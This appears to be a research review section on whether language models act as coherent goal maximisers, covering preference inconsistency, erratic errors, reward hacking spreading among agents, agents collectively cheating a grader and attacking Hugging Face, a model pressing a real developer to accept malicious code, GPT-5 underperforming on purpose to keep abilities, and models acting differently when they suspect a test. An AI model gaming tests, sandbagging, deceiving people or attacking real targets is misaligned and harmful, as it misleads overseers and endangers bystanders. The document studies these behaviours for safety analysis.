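Models' answers can also depend heavily on how a question is worded. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), 82 models faced a choice between their own interests and a group's, described in two logically equivalent ways. They chose the same option 4.3% of the time under the first description and 68.8% under the second. A maximiser that cared only about outcomes would have answered the same way both times. Some models are more consistent than others, though. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares how 30 models choose between earlier and later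 rewards in eight settings. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points between settings, while others' barely changed.

Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the two orders in which each pair of options was presented before fitting utilities, which can hide choices that depend on the order. A model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent between all the options.

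In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models to compare cities, isotopes, jokes and the possible victims of a runaway car. Even with the wording and order fixed, they found circular preferences that random variation around a single ranking couldn't explain. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

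A model that switches between several consistent rankings could produce such circles. Suppose it answers a third of the time from the ranking A, B, C, a third from B, C, A and a third from C, A, B. It then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. Chawla and colleagues often predicted answers better with a mixture like this than with one ranking. The mixture resembles the committee that Wentworth and Lorell imagined, except that a single ranking decides each answer, whereas every committee member holds a veto. Some models needed only one ranking for some subjects. Google's Gemma 4 31B needed one for the car dilemmas but about three for the jokes.

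Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether preferences carry over to new cases. They took 100 of the events that Mazeika and colleagues had used and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. When models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. The models then compared each of the seven versions with the same unrelated event. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one, but on average the models kept to this order in only 60% of cases. Bigger models did not do consistently better, while time to reason usually helped:

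| Model | In order, without reasoning | In order, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |
| GLM-4.5 | 80% | 71% |

The test is strict because one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. Most of the answers followed the right trend, so a utility function describes these models roughly but misses a lot of detail. The results in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) were also mixed. Models scored between 0.957 and 1 for transitivity, where 1 is perfect. But they failed another standard requirement, that adding a third option shouldn't change how an agent compares the first two.

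Consistent stated preferences may also have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models and could predict 94% of held-back choices. They then had the same models write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a cause the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know about the offer preferred the work for the high-ranked cause 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

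The models could have done better, because when told to try hard they produced the preferred entry 77% of the time. They also paid attention to the sponsor, since their work got worse when the offer was to fund something harmful. They may have doubted that the offer was real. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a model's stated preferences as its final goals.

### Whether failures are systematic or erratic

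A maximiser with the wrong goal should keep failing in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models do this by giving them each question at least 30 times and splitting their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and one whose errors have no consistent direction scores 1.

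Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that was erratic. This was true even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were less erratic on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the erratic share stayed level or rose as size increased.

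Sonnet 4 also gave a different answer almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected. This doesn't look like a settled desire to survive, although answering a question is very different from facing a real shutdown.

These results are limited evidence against the idea that capability automatically brings coherence, because a model can behave less erratically overall even when a larger share of its error is erratic. If a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, its incoherence is 40%. If a larger model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2, its incoherence is 67%, though its variance is half as large.

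The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues think the models' training rewarded the right things on these tasks. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, systematic errors would come to dominate as models improve. The argument about maximisers is mainly about such cases.

An agent's behaviour can also vary between attempts while its aim stays steady within each one. For example, an agent might decide to break into a computer in only one attempt out of ten, but then work at it for days.

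*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposed measuring this kind of persistence more directly, by asking how much more likely a policy is to come from pursuing a randomly chosen goal than from choosing actions at random. In artificial worlds with ten states, high-scoring policies tended to reach more states and stay put less, as Turner and colleagues' theorems suggest. A trial on Llama 2, an old language model, only distinguished between training methods and did not identify any goal.

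### Cheating on tests

Models often cheat on hard tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. According to a 2026 report in eWeek, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR doesn't consider its test reliable at the higher figure, but the gap shows that much of the model's apparent success came from cheating.

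*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how cheating spreads. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests of their code was faulty and rejected correct code. Their instructions forbade writing code designed to get past the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

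Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. An agent that cared only about passing would have cheated in every case, as long as it could work out how. Vaid considers two explanations for the difference:

- **Permission.** Agents may take an accepted cheat as a sign that cheating is allowed. When the instructions said that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated without seeing an example. Only 4 of 68 did so without that sentence.
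- **Method.** A teammate's cheat shows agents how to pass. An AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat in one experiment, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a rejected or accepted cheat still went on to cheat.

Both explanations seem partly right, but the effect may not last. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those who had not seen one accepted. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. This suggests that the cheating depended largely on the agent's current conversation and not on a lasting goal.

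Cheating also spread without any sign of approval. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread. One capable model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

Google DeepMind saw something similar when it gave 100 agents 71 open mathematical problems. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, the agents had solved 37 of them correctly within an hour when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, the exploit spread among the agents, who used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved. DeepMind reported that some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure.

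Very little of this evidence shows edge instantiation, in which the highest-scoring solution is an extreme one. The cheating code in Vaid's experiments earned the same pass that honest code would have earned from a sound test. A simpler explanation for the cheating is that the test stopped measuring the task, cheating was the only way to pass, and other agents seemed to be getting away with it. The experiments still support a more basic part of the argument, that a system can pursue a measure at the expense of what people wanted to measure.

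Most everyday requests don't lead to cheating, probably because honest work usually succeeds. If a model has a 95% chance of writing a working program honestly, cheating can improve its chance of passing by at most 5 percentage points. If the test is faulty and no honest program can pass it, cheating can improve that chance by 100 points. A full maximiser would cheat for the 5 points too, unless it valued something that counted against cheating. The honesty of most models on easy tasks therefore suggests that training has given them a reason not to cheat, or that they follow learned ways of working without searching for the highest score.

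Amodei and other critics would have expected this. Defenders of the argument can reply that a weak reason not to cheat won't prevent cheating once the gain is large enough, just as a small penalty failed to protect the off switch.

Models' stated preferences also make extremes less attractive. Mazeika and colleagues found that a logarithm often fitted how models valued larger quantities of something, such as lives saved. The value of each extra unit then falls quickly, as it did under the logarithmic goal that preserved some of the woodland. But this would protect people only if those preferences guided the models' actions, and Zhou and Ackerman's results cast doubt on that.

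### Agents that attacked real targets

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a very hard cybersecurity test. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a message board that one of them had set up. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and formed a hierarchy in which one agent gave jobs to the others. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

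OpenAI let outside investigators study the agents' messages and reasoning on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) says that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on any of the tasks. They then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept their cheats, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test calculated their scores.

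This is strong evidence for instrumental convergence in a limited form. The agents gathered information, gained access to other computers, recruited help and used deception to achieve something as trivial as a good score. The defenders predicted this kind of behaviour years before such agents existed. The agents' behaviour also shows that language models can work towards an aim for days, even though they often give inconsistent answers to simple questions about their preferences.

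The agents' behaviour fits the theory less well in other ways. They kept working after they had a way to cheat, but the published version of the test penalises answers that an agent finds in an unintended way, so they had good reason to expect the scorer to reject theirs. Their persistence looked a little like that of Bostrom's paperclip maker, which keeps checking its count because it can never be certain, but they weren't going to extremes for a tiny increase in their chance of success.

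The agents didn't try to keep themselves running either. When the agent that had created the message board was running out of computing budget, it handed its work to a new agent with more resources. The off-switch calculation predicts this behaviour for an agent that cares about its task and has a good replacement.

The 1,200 agents were also at most about 6% of those running. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Other agents may therefore have had less influence than it appears from the numbers. The test itself also contributed, because perhaps 30% to 40% of its targets could not be attacked in the intended way. At least one agent recognised the plan as malicious and stayed out of it.

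The investigators could say little about how common such behaviour is. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had also deactivated the model responsible for most of the activity, so the investigators couldn't rerun it under different conditions.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident in the same month. It ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times with several models. According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of these runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, which Willison quotes from the institute's technical paper, Mythos 5 tried to solve the challenge by persuading the maintainer of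 a real software project to accept malicious code. As far as the institute knows, nobody was harmed.

Mythos 5 may have thought that it was all part of the exercise. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model reasoned that the website it was using was probably real, yet treated the developers there as part of the test. This excuse is stronger in four other incidents that Anthropic has reported, because Anthropic's evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake.

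In its first account of the incident, AISI couldn't say for certain when the agent understood it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional. The incident is therefore weaker evidence about how Mythos 5 would treat bystanders it knew were real.

### Protecting goals and abilities

There is less evidence that models protect their goals. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare futures in which their preferences had reversed with other events. Larger models were more opposed to changes in preferences they held strongly. Bostrom's claim that agents will want to keep their final goals predicts this, but the models were only expressing an opinion, and Mazeika and colleagues say the finding doesn't show models resisting such changes.

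*Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, by the safety lab Apollo Research, describes tests in which GPT-5 sometimes did badly on purpose to avoid losing abilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. GPT-5 deceived people less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. How much it deceived people depended heavily on the goals Apollo gave it, some of which came in instructions that began "Your only goal is X".

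GPT-5 was protecting a means to its goal, as defenders of the argument would expect. But it had been instructed to care about only one thing, whereas defenders claim that such single-mindedness will arise by default. The result is therefore better evidence of what a single-minded agent would do than of whether developers will end up with one.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

An agent might break into a computer to gain power for some purpose of its own, to complete its task, or because training has given it a habit of doing whatever scores well. Nothing published about these incidents points to a hidden purpose. A month before the attack on Hugging Face, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had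 done anything egregious to gain long-term power. The July incidents mostly fit this description.

The agents weren't pursuing their tasks as people intended them, either. OpenAI wanted to find out how good its agents were at cybersecurity, which it can't learn from stolen or faked answers. The agents' behaviour fits an aim of scoring well, which training strengthens whenever a flawed test rewards cheating. It is harder to tell whether the agents have a goal of scoring well or just habits that tend to produce high scores. The jump from 7% to 94% in Vaid's experiments looks like a habit that depends on circumstances, while days of planning, recruitment and deception look more like the pursuit of a goal.

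Yudkowsky and Soares expected training on hard tasks to produce more determined agents with aims that nobody chose, and the July incidents support that prediction. Barnett and colleagues expected motives close to what training rewards, with reward hacking among the likely faults, and the incidents fit their prediction just as well. The two sides differ most about what such agents would do with far more power. An agent that wants a high score on one test has little use for the rest of the world once the test is over, unlike an agent with an open-ended aim.

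Models' awareness of being tested makes these results harder to interpret. OpenAI found that by the end of one kind of training, a model's reasoning about tests and rewards had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested. A model may also guess correctly that it is in a safety test but misjudge what the test rewards. For example, it might follow a dangerous instruction because it thinks the testers want obedience.

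A model can look safer than it is if it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model attacks real targets 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 95% of tests, it will attack in about 2% of them. If it is suspicious only 10% of the time in ordinary use, it will attack in about 18% of similar situations there.
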